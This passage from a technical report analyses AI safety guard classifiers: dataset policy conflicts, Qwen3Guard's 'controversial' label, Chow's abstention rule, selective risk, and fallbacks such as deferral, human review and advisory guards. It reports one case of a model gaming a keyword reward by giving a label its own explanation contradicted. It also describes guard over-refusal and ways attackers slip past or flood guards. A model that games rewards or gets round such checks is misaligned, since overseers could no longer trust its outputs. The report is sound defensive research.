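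Much of that gap may come from differences in policy rather than ambiguous inputs. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime, which fits its narrow policy. The two guards may disagree about a response that helps with fraud even when it is clear how each policy applies. Several guards may also confidently agree on a wrong answer if they were trained on the same carelessly mislabelled data.

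Safety datasets apply different policies. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard fits the labels in the Aegis dataset but is too restrictive for OpenAI's moderation dataset. Such conflicts were more common for prompts than for responses. The team attributes this to some policies letting borderline prompts through and relying on the main model to answer safely, while others block them at the start.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows how much labels based on the prompt can differ from labels based on the reply. Of its 6,000 prompts, 53% had a "malicious" label, but only 509 (8.5%) drew a harmful reply from at least one of seven models, and only 18 from all seven. A malicious prompt that gets a safe reply is not ambiguous, because one label describes the prompt and the other describes what happened when a model answered it.

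Careless labelling can also look like a policy conflict. If a dataset's annotators often overlooked fraud, its labels would look like those of a policy that permits fraud. Telling the two apart requires checking the labels against the written policy, which many datasets do not provide.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Human annotation and synthetic data had produced few examples for Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", so the Qwen Team created the labels from disagreement between models:

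1. Split the training data, about 1.19 million examples, into two halves.
2. Train two guards on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one is more permissive and the other stricter.
3. Let both guards label the second half. Where they conflict, mark the example "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Use a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining errors.

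(The team writes that the strict guard was the one with extra safe examples. This contradicts its own finding that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, and is probably a slip.)

This label marks content near a guard's decision boundary, whether or not people disagree about it. That may include clear cases that the guards had not learned. The last step removed some of these errors, but it raised average F1 by at most about one point.

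The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 when controversial content counts as unsafe (strict mode) and as safe (loose mode).

| Benchmark | What the guard judges | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | Prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | Prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| RTP-LX, English | Prompts | 92.1 | 74.8 |
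| RTP-LX, Arabic | Prompts | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| SafeRLHF | Responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest | Responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |

The choice of mode matters mostly for prompts. On the seven English response benchmarks, the modes never differ by more than 6.3 points. The Arabic result shows that testing in English can mislead operators who are choosing a mode. Switching to loose mode can only remove flags, so the fall in F1 must come from harmful prompts that the guard now lets through.

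The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label, which had an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. On ToxicChat, the version with the label scored about 10 points higher in its better mode and 5 points lower in its worse mode. On Aegis, it scored about 5 points higher in its better mode and 11 points lower in its worse mode. The label therefore helps operators who know which policy they want, but it can reduce performance for those who guess wrong.

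### Are two modes too coarse?

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that two modes are too coarse because an operator has to accept or reject all controversial content at once. Their guard has only two labels, but the operator can choose the banned categories and the threshold for each request. A bank could be strict about fraud, while a fiction-writing site could allow political content.

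The objection is partly overstated. Qwen3Guard also names the category of harm, so an operator could count controversial content as unsafe for self-harm and as safe for politics. Qwen3Guard can use a threshold too, although Wang and Li also argue that it cannot because it writes its verdict as text. The label words in that text have probabilities like any other tokens, and Ding and colleagues used them to set thresholds.

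Ding and colleagues' benchmark, FlexBench, sorts prompts and responses into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict policy counts everything above benign as harmful, a moderate one also allows low-severity content, and a loose one blocks only the top two tiers. They used separate data to choose the best threshold for each policy. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 83.0 under the strict policy, 75.2 under the moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one.

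A threshold was therefore possible, but it did not adapt the guard well. Some of the fall in F1 comes from the test's design. Half of the items are benign and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers, so the harmful share drops from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. This change would lower the F1 of a program that flags everything from 67 to 40. Ding and colleagues' own guard, FlexGuard, gives a severity score from 0 to 100. Its F1 fell only from 84.0 to 78.3, though it had the advantage of training on the same severity scale. The test was also unfair to Qwen3Guard in one respect, because it calculated that guard's score from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and ignored that of "controversial".

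Wang and Li's results do not settle the matter. On six English prompt benchmarks, their guard had an average F1 of 87.1, against 83.9 for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode and 84.3 in loose mode. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 88.3, but this requires knowing each benchmark's policy. Wang and Li report no results at different thresholds, so their figures compare two guards rather than two ways of adjusting the same guard. Their multilingual comparison is unreliable because many of its figures for Qwen3Guard do not match the Qwen Team's. For the less common languages in RTP-LX, for example, they give the 8-billion-parameter model an F1 of 83.7 in loose mode, while the Qwen Team reports 43.9.

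A finer threshold helps only if the scores are spread out. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence than their own guard did. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 would not correct any of those errors. When a guard is trained on two labels, a score of 0.6 measures the guard's confidence that the content crosses one particular line. It does not mean that the content is moderately harmful, and an operator who wants a looser policy needs to know how severe the harm is.

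### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity use

A developer can also write down in advance how to treat each kind of borderline case. In July 2026, Anthropic published four categories for the cybersecurity classifiers used with its Fable 5 model.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
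| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing how malware works | Allow, and treat blocks as false positives |

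The Qwen Team put all contested content under one label, whereas Anthropic divides it by how much the help would benefit attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic's categories settle some dual-use cases by rule. For example, Anthropic prohibits help with techniques for evading security software, even though defenders regularly use them, because the potential harm is so high.

Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The classifier doesn't have this information, so the policy blocks both, which makes the label clear but also stops honest testers. For its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic supplies some of the missing context through a verification programme, which gives approved security professionals three levels of access for work such as authorised penetration tests. Users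 without approval can still look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, according to Anthropic, but a classifier often can't determine who owns that code.

Even detailed categories leave some inputs ambiguous. Whether a request to find a vulnerability is high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can do, which isn't in the prompt. The answer also changes as those models improve, so a classifier trained on today's labels can become wrong even if users keep asking the same things. Some category boundaries are also unclear. Debugging malware is prohibited while reverse-engineering it is benign, but an analyst may need to do both to get a broken sample running on an isolated machine for study.

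## When abstaining beats deciding

A guard can abstain when a request stays ambiguous even under detailed written categories. A person or another system then has to decide, which takes time and money, and that decision can be wrong too. Abstaining is worthwhile only when its expected loss is lower than that of both allowing and blocking the request.

### What counts as abstention

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) describes abstention as an output outside the set of defined answers to a question. If the question is whether a prompt is safe, a guard that abstains answers neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

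Research on chatbots often uses "abstention" differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as refusing to answer a query, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because the answer could do harm. A blocked prompt is an abstention by that definition, but this report counts it as a decision, because the guard has classified the prompt as unsafe.

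A middle label is not abstention either. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" is a third answer, and the guard can be 99% confident in it.

Confidence alone doesn't determine whether a guard abstains. A guard that must return a verdict will do so even at 51% confidence. It can also make sense to abstain on a prompt with only a 1% chance of harm. A "safe" verdict would be right 99 times out of 100, but the one miss might be worse than having to check all 100 prompts.

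### Chow's rule

In 1957, the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow worked out when a machine reading printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) credit the 1970 paper with the loss-based form of the rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss unless that loss is higher than the loss from rejecting.

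Suppose a guard receives a request that is harmful with probability p. A miss incurs a loss of M, a false block a loss of B and abstaining a loss of A, while correct verdicts incur none. The expected loss is then pM for allowing the request, (1 − p)B for blocking it and A for abstaining. Comparing these expected losses in pairs gives the thresholds on p.

1. Without abstention, allowing is cheaper than blocking when pM < (1 − p)B, which means p < B / (B + M).
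2. Abstaining is cheaper than allowing when A < pM, which means p > A / M.
3. Abstaining is cheaper than blocking when A < (1 − p)B, which means p < 1 − A / B.

Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, so M = 100 and B = 1, and abstaining carries a loss of 0.2. Without abstention, the guard should block every request with an attack probability above 1/101, or about 0.01. With abstention, it should allow requests below 0.002, block those above 0.8 and abstain in between.

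| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Block |

With abstention, requests whose probability of being harmful is between 0.002 and 0.8 get a second look. Under the old threshold of 0.01, those below it passed and those above it were blocked, even though at a probability of 0.05, 19 out of 20 requests are benign.

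The band disappears if the loss from abstaining exceeds BM / (B + M), which is 0.99 in this example. Allowing and blocking both have this expected loss at the single threshold, and it is the highest the guard can face without abstention.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to either error and a penalty of c to abstaining. Under this rule, a classifier abstains when the estimated probability of an attack is between c and 1 − c, which is between 0.2 and 0.8 when c = 0.2. Making the penalty for a miss 100 times as large lowers the "allow" threshold from 0.2 to 0.002 but leaves the "block" threshold at 0.8.

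Email filters have the opposite problem, because losing a legitimate message is usually worse than receiving spam. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* describes earlier experiments in which one blocked legitimate message counted as much as 999 spam messages let through. The single threshold for blocking a message is then a 99.9% probability that it is spam.

### When the alternative also helps attackers

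A flat cost A assumes that abstaining costs the same whoever sent the request. But if the system passes a doubtful request to a second classifier, that classifier will miss some attacks, and a miss costs far more than a delay. So let abstaining cost a on a benign request and h on a harmful one. Its expected cost is (1 − p)a + ph, and the thresholds become:

- allow when p < a / (a + M − h)
- block when p > (B − a) / (B − a + h)

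With a = 0.2 and h = 5, the guard should allow requests whose probability of being harmful is below 0.0021 and block those above 0.14. A second classifier would have these costs if it were free to run, wrongly blocked 20% of the benign requests it receives, and missed 5% of the harmful ones. The blocking threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.14 because abstaining on a probable attack now gives the attacker another chance.

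| Cost of abstaining on a harmful request (h) | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.0040 | 0.016 |
| 80 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

At h = 80 the two thresholds meet, so abstention is never worthwhile. In general, the abstention band exists only if a/B + h/M is less than 1.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same formulas to robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner sets the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20 and for refusing a clear one at 4. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should proceed when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 5%), refuse when it is above 60%, and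 ask in between.

Derner also shows how to measure the penalty for asking rather than guess it, by adding the penalty for the question itself to the expected penalty for the decision that follows. The extra point for unsafe instructions corresponds to a robot that carries out one in 20 of them after the person insists, since 1/20 × 20 = 1.

Derner tested CATWAY with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of these told the model the penalties and asked it to pick the action with the lowest penalty. The comparison favours CATWAY because Derner had fitted it to 432 labelled household instructions, while the simpler approaches used none. In two new robot settings, CATWAY's penalty was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons,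 though never significantly higher. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

### Coverage and selective risk

An operator also needs to know how often a guard abstains and how many errors remain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classifiers that can abstain, and described each one by its coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier decides itself. Selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, which is its error rate if every error counts as one.

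Abstaining on more inputs usually lowers the selective risk, and a risk-coverage curve shows by how much:

1. Rank the verdicts on a labelled test set from most to least trustworthy, for example by confidence.
2. Accept the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on up to 100%.
3. Plot the error rate among the accepted verdicts at each step.

In Hu's test of Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, the curve rises from an error rate of 4.4% at 50% coverage to 13.6% at full coverage. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Some methods train a model to abstain and have no adjustable threshold, so they give only one point on the curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison should then adjust the other method to the same coverage and compare the risks there. Otherwise a method can look accurate just because it abstains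 on everything difficult.

An operator who cannot assign a loss to abstention can set a target on this curve instead. They can cap the selective risk and decide as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage, for example at 98% if reviewers can handle only 2% of traffic, and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that these two approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the inputs by expected loss and abstain on those above a cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the first approach into a method for neural networks. The user sets a maximum risk, and the classifier abstains often enough to stay within it with high probability.

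Very low error targets can be unattainable. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied classifiers that must never make an error, assuming that a perfect rule exists. The best strategy is to decide only when every rule consistent with the training data gives the same answer. But with some data, even a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight line would have to abstain on everything. Ambiguous prompts make the problem harder, because no rule can label them all correctly from the text alone.

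Most published curves count a miss and a false block as one error each, which can lead a classifier to abstain on the wrong cases first. If a miss has a loss of M = 100 and a false block has a loss of B = 1, allowing a request with a 0.5% chance of harm and blocking one with a 50% chance of harm both have an expected loss of 0.5. A ranking by confidence would still accept the first verdict, at 99.5%, long before the second, at 50%. An operator who cares more about misses should rank by expected loss and weight the errors on the curve in the same way.

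### CorrectGuard: a second model that checks the verdict

Some guards return only a verdict, so operators have no score for deciding when to abstain. Privacy rules may also prevent staff from reading live requests to check the verdicts. *CorrectGuard*, published by Microsoft researchers in October 2026, addresses both problems with a separate "correctness model", which takes the text and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right.

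The researchers tested it on three guards: Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

1. They ran each guard on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract information, and benign text, and recorded which verdicts matched the labels.
2. They trained correctness models on 12 of the datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every dataset.
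3. They ranked the verdicts by estimated correctness, accepted those above a cut-off and abstained on the rest.

The guards did badly on these datasets, with average accuracy between 58% and 69%. They missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and flagged 6% to 10% of benign ones. For Qwen3Guard, the best selector at low error rates was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Its scores made it possible to keep about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts at a 10% error rate and 60% at 20%. Across the three guards, the best correctness models kept 24% to 36% of verdicts at a 10% error rate and 38% to 52% at 15%.

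Out of 1,000 Qwen3Guard verdicts, about 360 would be accepted, 36 of them wrong, and the other 640 would need another decision. Accepting 600 would raise the number of wrong verdicts to 120, so 84 of the additional 240 (35%) would be wrong. The average risk of 20% hides this higher error rate, whereas Chow's rule would compare the expected loss from accepting each additional verdict with the loss from abstaining. The guards' error rates without abstention ranged from 33% to 44%, so at least half of the 400 least trusted verdicts must be wrong.

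Qwen2.5-7B was useful for ranking but poor at judging single verdicts. It correctly judged whether a Qwen3Guard verdict was right 70% of the time, barely better than the 68% from trusting every verdict. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples in its prompt, reached 76% to 79%. But it returned a one-letter answer without a probability, so the researchers could not use it to draw a risk-coverage curve.

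They also tried a version for services where not even a machine is allowed to read the text. It replaces each request with a noisy string of bits derived from the request's meaning. At 10% risk, this version kept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and under 2% of those from each of the other two guards.

An operator should not expect the 36% to carry over to live traffic. The researchers used the test labels to find the 10% risk point, and an operator in this situation doesn't have those labels. The correctness scores are too badly calibrated on new datasets to replace them. The curves also pool all 13 datasets, so the accepted verdicts may come mostly from datasets that are easy for the guard. Because the selective risk counts both kinds of error equally, the 36 wrong verdicts could be mostly misses. The study compared the correctness models with accepting verdicts in no particular order,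 but not with using the guards' own token probabilities, which might have worked as well where they are available.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is right, though small errors matter only near the thresholds. If blocking starts at 0.8, the guard blocks a request whether its chance of harm is 88% or 96%. Near the lower threshold, however, a small error can greatly increase the expected loss. If the guard estimates p as 0.001 for a group of requests and the true figure is 0.01, it allows them at an expected loss of 1 each, whereas abstaining would have a loss of 0.2 each.

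Checking such low probabilities takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that less than 0.2% of a group of requests is harmful, an operator would need to label about 1,500 randomly chosen requests from the group and find no harmful ones.

A coarse estimate can also make the rule useless. Derner tested a version that sampled ten answers from the model and estimated the probabilities from the vote alone. Because ten identical answers don't prove certainty, the formula reserves some probability for answers the model did not give. For two of the six model configurations, it reserved so much that the robot never carried out a clear instruction. The same would happen to a guard that used a standard correction. Ten "safe" answers out of ten would still give a 4.5% probability of harm, far above an "allow" threshold of 0.2%, so the guard would never allow anything.

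The thresholds apply to the probability of harm in live traffic, not to the raw score. For a guard calibrated on half-harmful data and used where 0.1% of requests are harmful, probabilities of 0.002 and 0.8 correspond to scores of about 0.67 and 0.9997. This makes it hard to judge thresholds that developers choose by hand. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a Bangla-language guard, blocks a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it for review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise allows it. A prompt that scores 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for "safe" therefore passes without review. If 0.40 were the true probability of harm, allowing the prompt would be better than blocking it only if a miss were less than 1.5 times as bad as a false block. But if the score is calibrated to equal shares of harmful and benign prompts, it corresponds to only a 0.07% chance of harm where 0.1%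 of traffic is harmful, and allowing the prompt would be right even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false block.

Even a well-calibrated guard can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Schuster distinguishes abstaining on ambiguous inputs from abstaining on outliers, which are unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs, but an unfamiliar attack may get a confident "safe" score, and the rule would then allow it. Detecting outliers therefore requires a separate check.

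### When the costs are unknown

Few operators can say how much harm a miss does. Over-blocking and missed attacks often harm different people, and the two harms have no common unit. Missing instructions for a weapon is also far worse than missing an insult. An operator can use a separate M for each category of harm, but each figure will still be rough.

In the simple version of the rule, an error in M affects only the "allow" threshold. If the loss from a miss is 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold should be 0.0002, and a guard that still uses 0.002 allows requests with an expected loss of up to 2, ten times the loss from abstaining. Overestimating M sends more requests for a second decision but doesn't make the guard block more. An error in B affects only the "block" threshold. At B = 0.25, the guard should block above 0.2 rather than 0.8.

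Setting a target for coverage or selective risk avoids stating a cost for abstention, but the operator still has to decide how to weigh the two errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits the rejection rates, then searches for two thresholds on the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful content caught against the share of benign content flagged at every threshold. The method needs neither exact probabilities nor costs, but to set the limits, the operator must judge how much inconvenience honest users should bear.

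### When the alternative is no better

Abstention is useful only if the decision that follows can separate harmful requests from benign ones. If every abstained request is blocked, then a = B and h = 0, so a/B + h/M equals 1 and the band disappears. The sum is also 1 if every abstained request passes, or if the reviewer decides at random. Ignoring running costs, the second decision helps only if its false positive rate and miss rate total less than 100%.

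Those rates must be measured on the requests that the guard passes on, which are harder to classify than average. A second classifier might miss 5% of harmful requests on an ordinary test set but 50% of those in the band. Then h is 50 instead of 5, and blocking should start at a 0.016 probability of harm instead of 0.14. An operator who keeps the old threshold would send requests with a 10% chance of harm to this classifier, with an expected loss of about 5.2 each, compared with 0.9 for blocking them.

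If reviewers receive more requests than they can handle, the queue grows and the loss from each abstention is higher than planned. The operator can then raise A until reviewers can keep up with the abstentions, which narrows the abstention band from both ends. In the example, doubling A to 0.4 means allowing requests below 0.004 and blocking those above 0.6.

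## What a system can do with a doubtful request

When a guard abstains, the system can get a second opinion on the request from a larger classifier or a person, let the main model answer under some restriction, or pass the request to a weaker model.

| Option | Cost to a benign user | What an attacker gets | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a stronger classifier | Sometimes a wrong block | A second chance of a miss | One more model call |
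| Ask a person | A long wait, and a stranger reads the request | A queue to flood | Minutes to days |
| Judge the drafted answer | Little, if the answer is harmless | A chance to slip a harmful draft past the check | Until the draft is ready |
| Advise the main model | A more cautious answer | A model that may ignore the advice | Milliseconds, or one more answer |
| Ask a question or help in part | Another message, or less detail | Room to lie, or pieces to combine | One exchange, or none |
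| Pause an agent before it acts | A request for details or approval | A chance to approve their own request | Seconds, then as long as the user takes |
| Use a weaker model | A less capable answer | The weaker model's help | One rerun |

### Deferral to a stronger classifier

A cascade runs a small guard on every request and a larger one only when the small guard's verdict is uncertain. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 18 guard models from four families on 10 benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before correction. The study tested three corrections: temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct a bias towards one verdict. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the observed rate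 of harm at similar scores, but never gives a higher score a lower rate. These methods brought ECE below 2.5% in most cases.

A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost 55% less to run. If running costs are proportional to size, the small guard costs 25% as much as the large one, so a total of 45% leaves room to defer about 20% of inputs to the large guard. A one-point drop in accuracy could still mean 10,000 more errors per million requests, ten times the number of harmful requests in the earlier example.

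Calibration does not show whether the larger classifier would do better on a given input. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how deferring by uncertainty can go wrong. The small classifier was a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations, and it judged whether a conversation was high-stakes rather than whether it broke a policy. It correctly gave a wrist scan report a low score, 0.051. But the cascade treated scores near the batch median as uncertain, so it deferred the report to a larger model, which wrongly scored it near 1. In another conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe gave a confident but wrong score, so the cascade did not defer the conversation to the larger model, which would have judged it correctly.

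Pona and colleagues instead trained a second probe to predict how much the larger model would help:

value of deferring = P_large(correct label) − P_small(correct label)

The value was −0.95 for the scan report and +1.00 for the car question. The second probe learns from past examples with known labels and scores from both models, because the correct label of a live request is unknown. With at most 35% of inputs deferred, this method was 2.8 points more accurate than ranking inputs by uncertainty. It also stopped deferring when further calls no longer helped. A statistical test on held-out data kept the deferred share within its limit with 90% confidence, but only for inputs that resemble that data.

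That condition does not hold under attack. A probe trained to find confident mistakes may catch some jailbreaks that the small guard scores as safe, but only if they resemble mistakes in the probe's training data.

### Deferral to people

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, looks for the form of oversight that meets a reliability target with the least resources. It notes that when a person gives the second opinion, the resource used is reviewers' effort, and reliability depends on the review process rather than on a larger model's accuracy.

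Suppose each review takes two minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, which is enough time for 180 reviews. The table shows how many reviewers a service with a million requests a day would need.

| Share of requests deferred | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 56 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 1,389 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 3,334 |

The last two rows show results for *UniGuard*. The guard decided about three quarters of test cases itself with its calibration penalty, and about two fifths without it. The version without the penalty had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but only because it decided so few. Live traffic contains more easy requests than a benchmark, so a real service would defer a smaller share, but poor calibration could still more than double the staff the service needs.

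Waiting times also grow sharply as reviewers approach full capacity, because requests do not arrive evenly. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. With two-minute reviews, the average wait is 8 minutes at 80% busy, 38 minutes at 95% and over three hours at 99%. A team sharing one queue has shorter waits, but its backlog still grows once requests exceed its capacity. The 56 reviewers in the table can handle 10,080 requests a day. If an attacker adds 2,000 borderline messages a day, the backlog grows by 1,920 a day and reaches almost a full day's work after five days.

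Few people will wait that long for a chatbot's reply. Human review is more practical for appeals, for investigating accounts, and for rare requests where a mistake would have serious consequences. It also requires someone to read the user's messages. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system for business customers that addresses this privacy concern by storing the data on the customer's own infrastructure and, by default, leaving any human review to the customer.

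### Judging the drafted answer

Most malicious prompts in the study of partial generation received only safe replies, so a guard that checks only the prompt may block requests that the main model would have handled safely. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) therefore introduces OutGuard, a guard that checks the answer and works with models that accept both images and text.

1. Collect the main model's answers to benign and harmful prompts, and have five language models vote on whether each answer is harmful. Refusals and warnings count as safe.
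2. For each layer of the main model, train a small classifier on the internal activations for the answer's tokens. The classifier learns to give more weight to the few tokens that make an answer harmful.
3. Keep the layers whose classifiers do well on validation data, and flag an answer if most of them vote to.

Li and Zhan tested OutGuard on LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5. On data like its training data, it missed 5.5% of harmful answers from LLaVA and 1.2% from Qwen, and wrongly flagged 7.5% and 6.3% of safe ones. On two unfamiliar datasets, it missed under 3% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged 21% and 26% of safe ones. Other guards often had far higher false-flag rates, but the comparison puts guards built to detect harmful prompts at a disadvantage. If such a guard blocks an attack that the main model would have refused anyway, the block counts as an error even though it doesn't affect any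 honest user.

XSTest avoids this problem because the prompts used from it are all benign, though they sound alarming. OutGuard did best on them, but it still wrongly refused 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. The other guards' rates ranged from 71% to 100%. Judging the answer doesn't help much if the classifier still reacts to alarming words.

OutGuard missed at most 3.5% of harmful answers under three kinds of jailbreak. These attacks were designed to fool the main model, so the result does not cover an attacker who also tries to fool OutGuard. Each decision took 0.21 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for a guard that reads the finished text. OutGuard's classifier uses the activations for all of the answer's tokens, so it can delay the response as other output guards do, although Li and Zhan describe the decision as coming before the answer is complete.

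### Advising the main model

A guard can also warn the main model and let it decide how to respond. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called GuardAdvisor that labels a request harmful or harmless and explains why. If the label is harmful, the system adds the explanation to the start of the prompt, and the main model answers under its own rules. A creative writing assistant might then respond to a sexual request with a non-explicit romantic scene, whereas a blocking guard would have refused.

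In the first of its two training stages, GuardAdvisor learned to imitate labels and explanations from a dataset of about 208,000 examples. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations. This stage made GuardAdvisor overcautious. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10,000 to 150,000, accuracy on harmful requests rose from 91.5% to 96.7%, but accuracy on harmless ones fell from 84.1% to 75.7%.

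The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each request and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn higher rewards. An early reward counted matching keywords, so the model could score well by labelling a request harmful while explaining that it was harmless. Huang and colleagues replaced it with a language model judge, which gives a reward of 1 if the label is right and the explanation agrees with it, and 0 otherwise. They also added harmless examples from datasets not used in the first stage, because without them the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but did worse on new harmless requests.

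| Training | Correct on harmless requests | Correct on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| Second stage, one new harmless dataset | 75.2% | 96.0% |
| Second stage, seven new datasets | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1% | 86.0% |

The second stage cut errors on harmless requests from 31% to 5% but raised them on harmful requests from 2% to 14%. The final model averages 90.5% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for WildGuard, so it is not clearly a better detector. Its possible advantage is that a false flag leads to a more cautious answer instead of a block. But a correct flag may not prevent harm, because a jailbreak that controls the main model could also override the warning.

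The published comparisons of answers do not test this trade-off, because they use prompts that the dataset itself labels harmless. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, a judge preferred the advised answer 63% of the time on prompts with typos and other noise, and 69% of the time on prompts that test honesty about a model's limits. The main evidence that advice reduces refusals on borderline requests is a pair of worked examples.

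GuardAdvisor takes about 22 milliseconds to produce its advice, while Llama-3.1-8B takes an average of 842 to answer a harmless prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole process adds 2.7% to response times if 0.1% of requests are harmful, counting a second answer for each harmful request. Their estimate leaves out false flags, and the figure would be about 7.6% if every error on harmless requests were a false flag that needed a second answer. Running GuardAdvisor while the main model begins its answer removes most of the delay, since the system interrupts the model only when there is a warning to add.

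### Partial help and questions

Developers can also train the main model to give whatever help is safe. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to comply fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the prompt. Safe-completion training instead judges the answer. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. A refusal that offers a safe alternative can also earn a reward.

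This suits dual-use requests, where knowing the user's intent would not settle how to respond. For the teacher's lesson on phishing, a model could explain the common tricks without writing a ready-to-send email. An honest user gets less detail but waits no longer for the answer. An attacker may be able to combine harmless-looking pieces from separate conversations, which a check on each answer alone will not catch. OutGuard and GuardAdvisor have a similar aim but work outside the main model, so an operator can add them without retraining it.

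Asking the user a question is more useful when the doubt comes from missing context, but only if honest users and attackers would answer differently. In the earlier laptop example, 5% of the people asking were thieves. If the model asks whose laptop it is and everyone replies "mine", the probability of theft is still 5%, and every honest user has had to send an extra message. Proof of ownership would settle the question, but a chatbot usually can't check it.

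### Pausing an agent before it acts

Questions are more useful for agents, models that act through software tools, because the missing information is often a plain detail, such as which of two employees should get a bonus. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose pausing an agent when one of three things is missing:

- **A required detail.** The agent asks for it. "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" is not enough if the company employs two Sarahs.
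- **Confirmation of the current state.** The agent makes one limited check, for example that a server has restarted, and hands the task to a person if it still can't tell.
- **Authority.** The agent states exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval.

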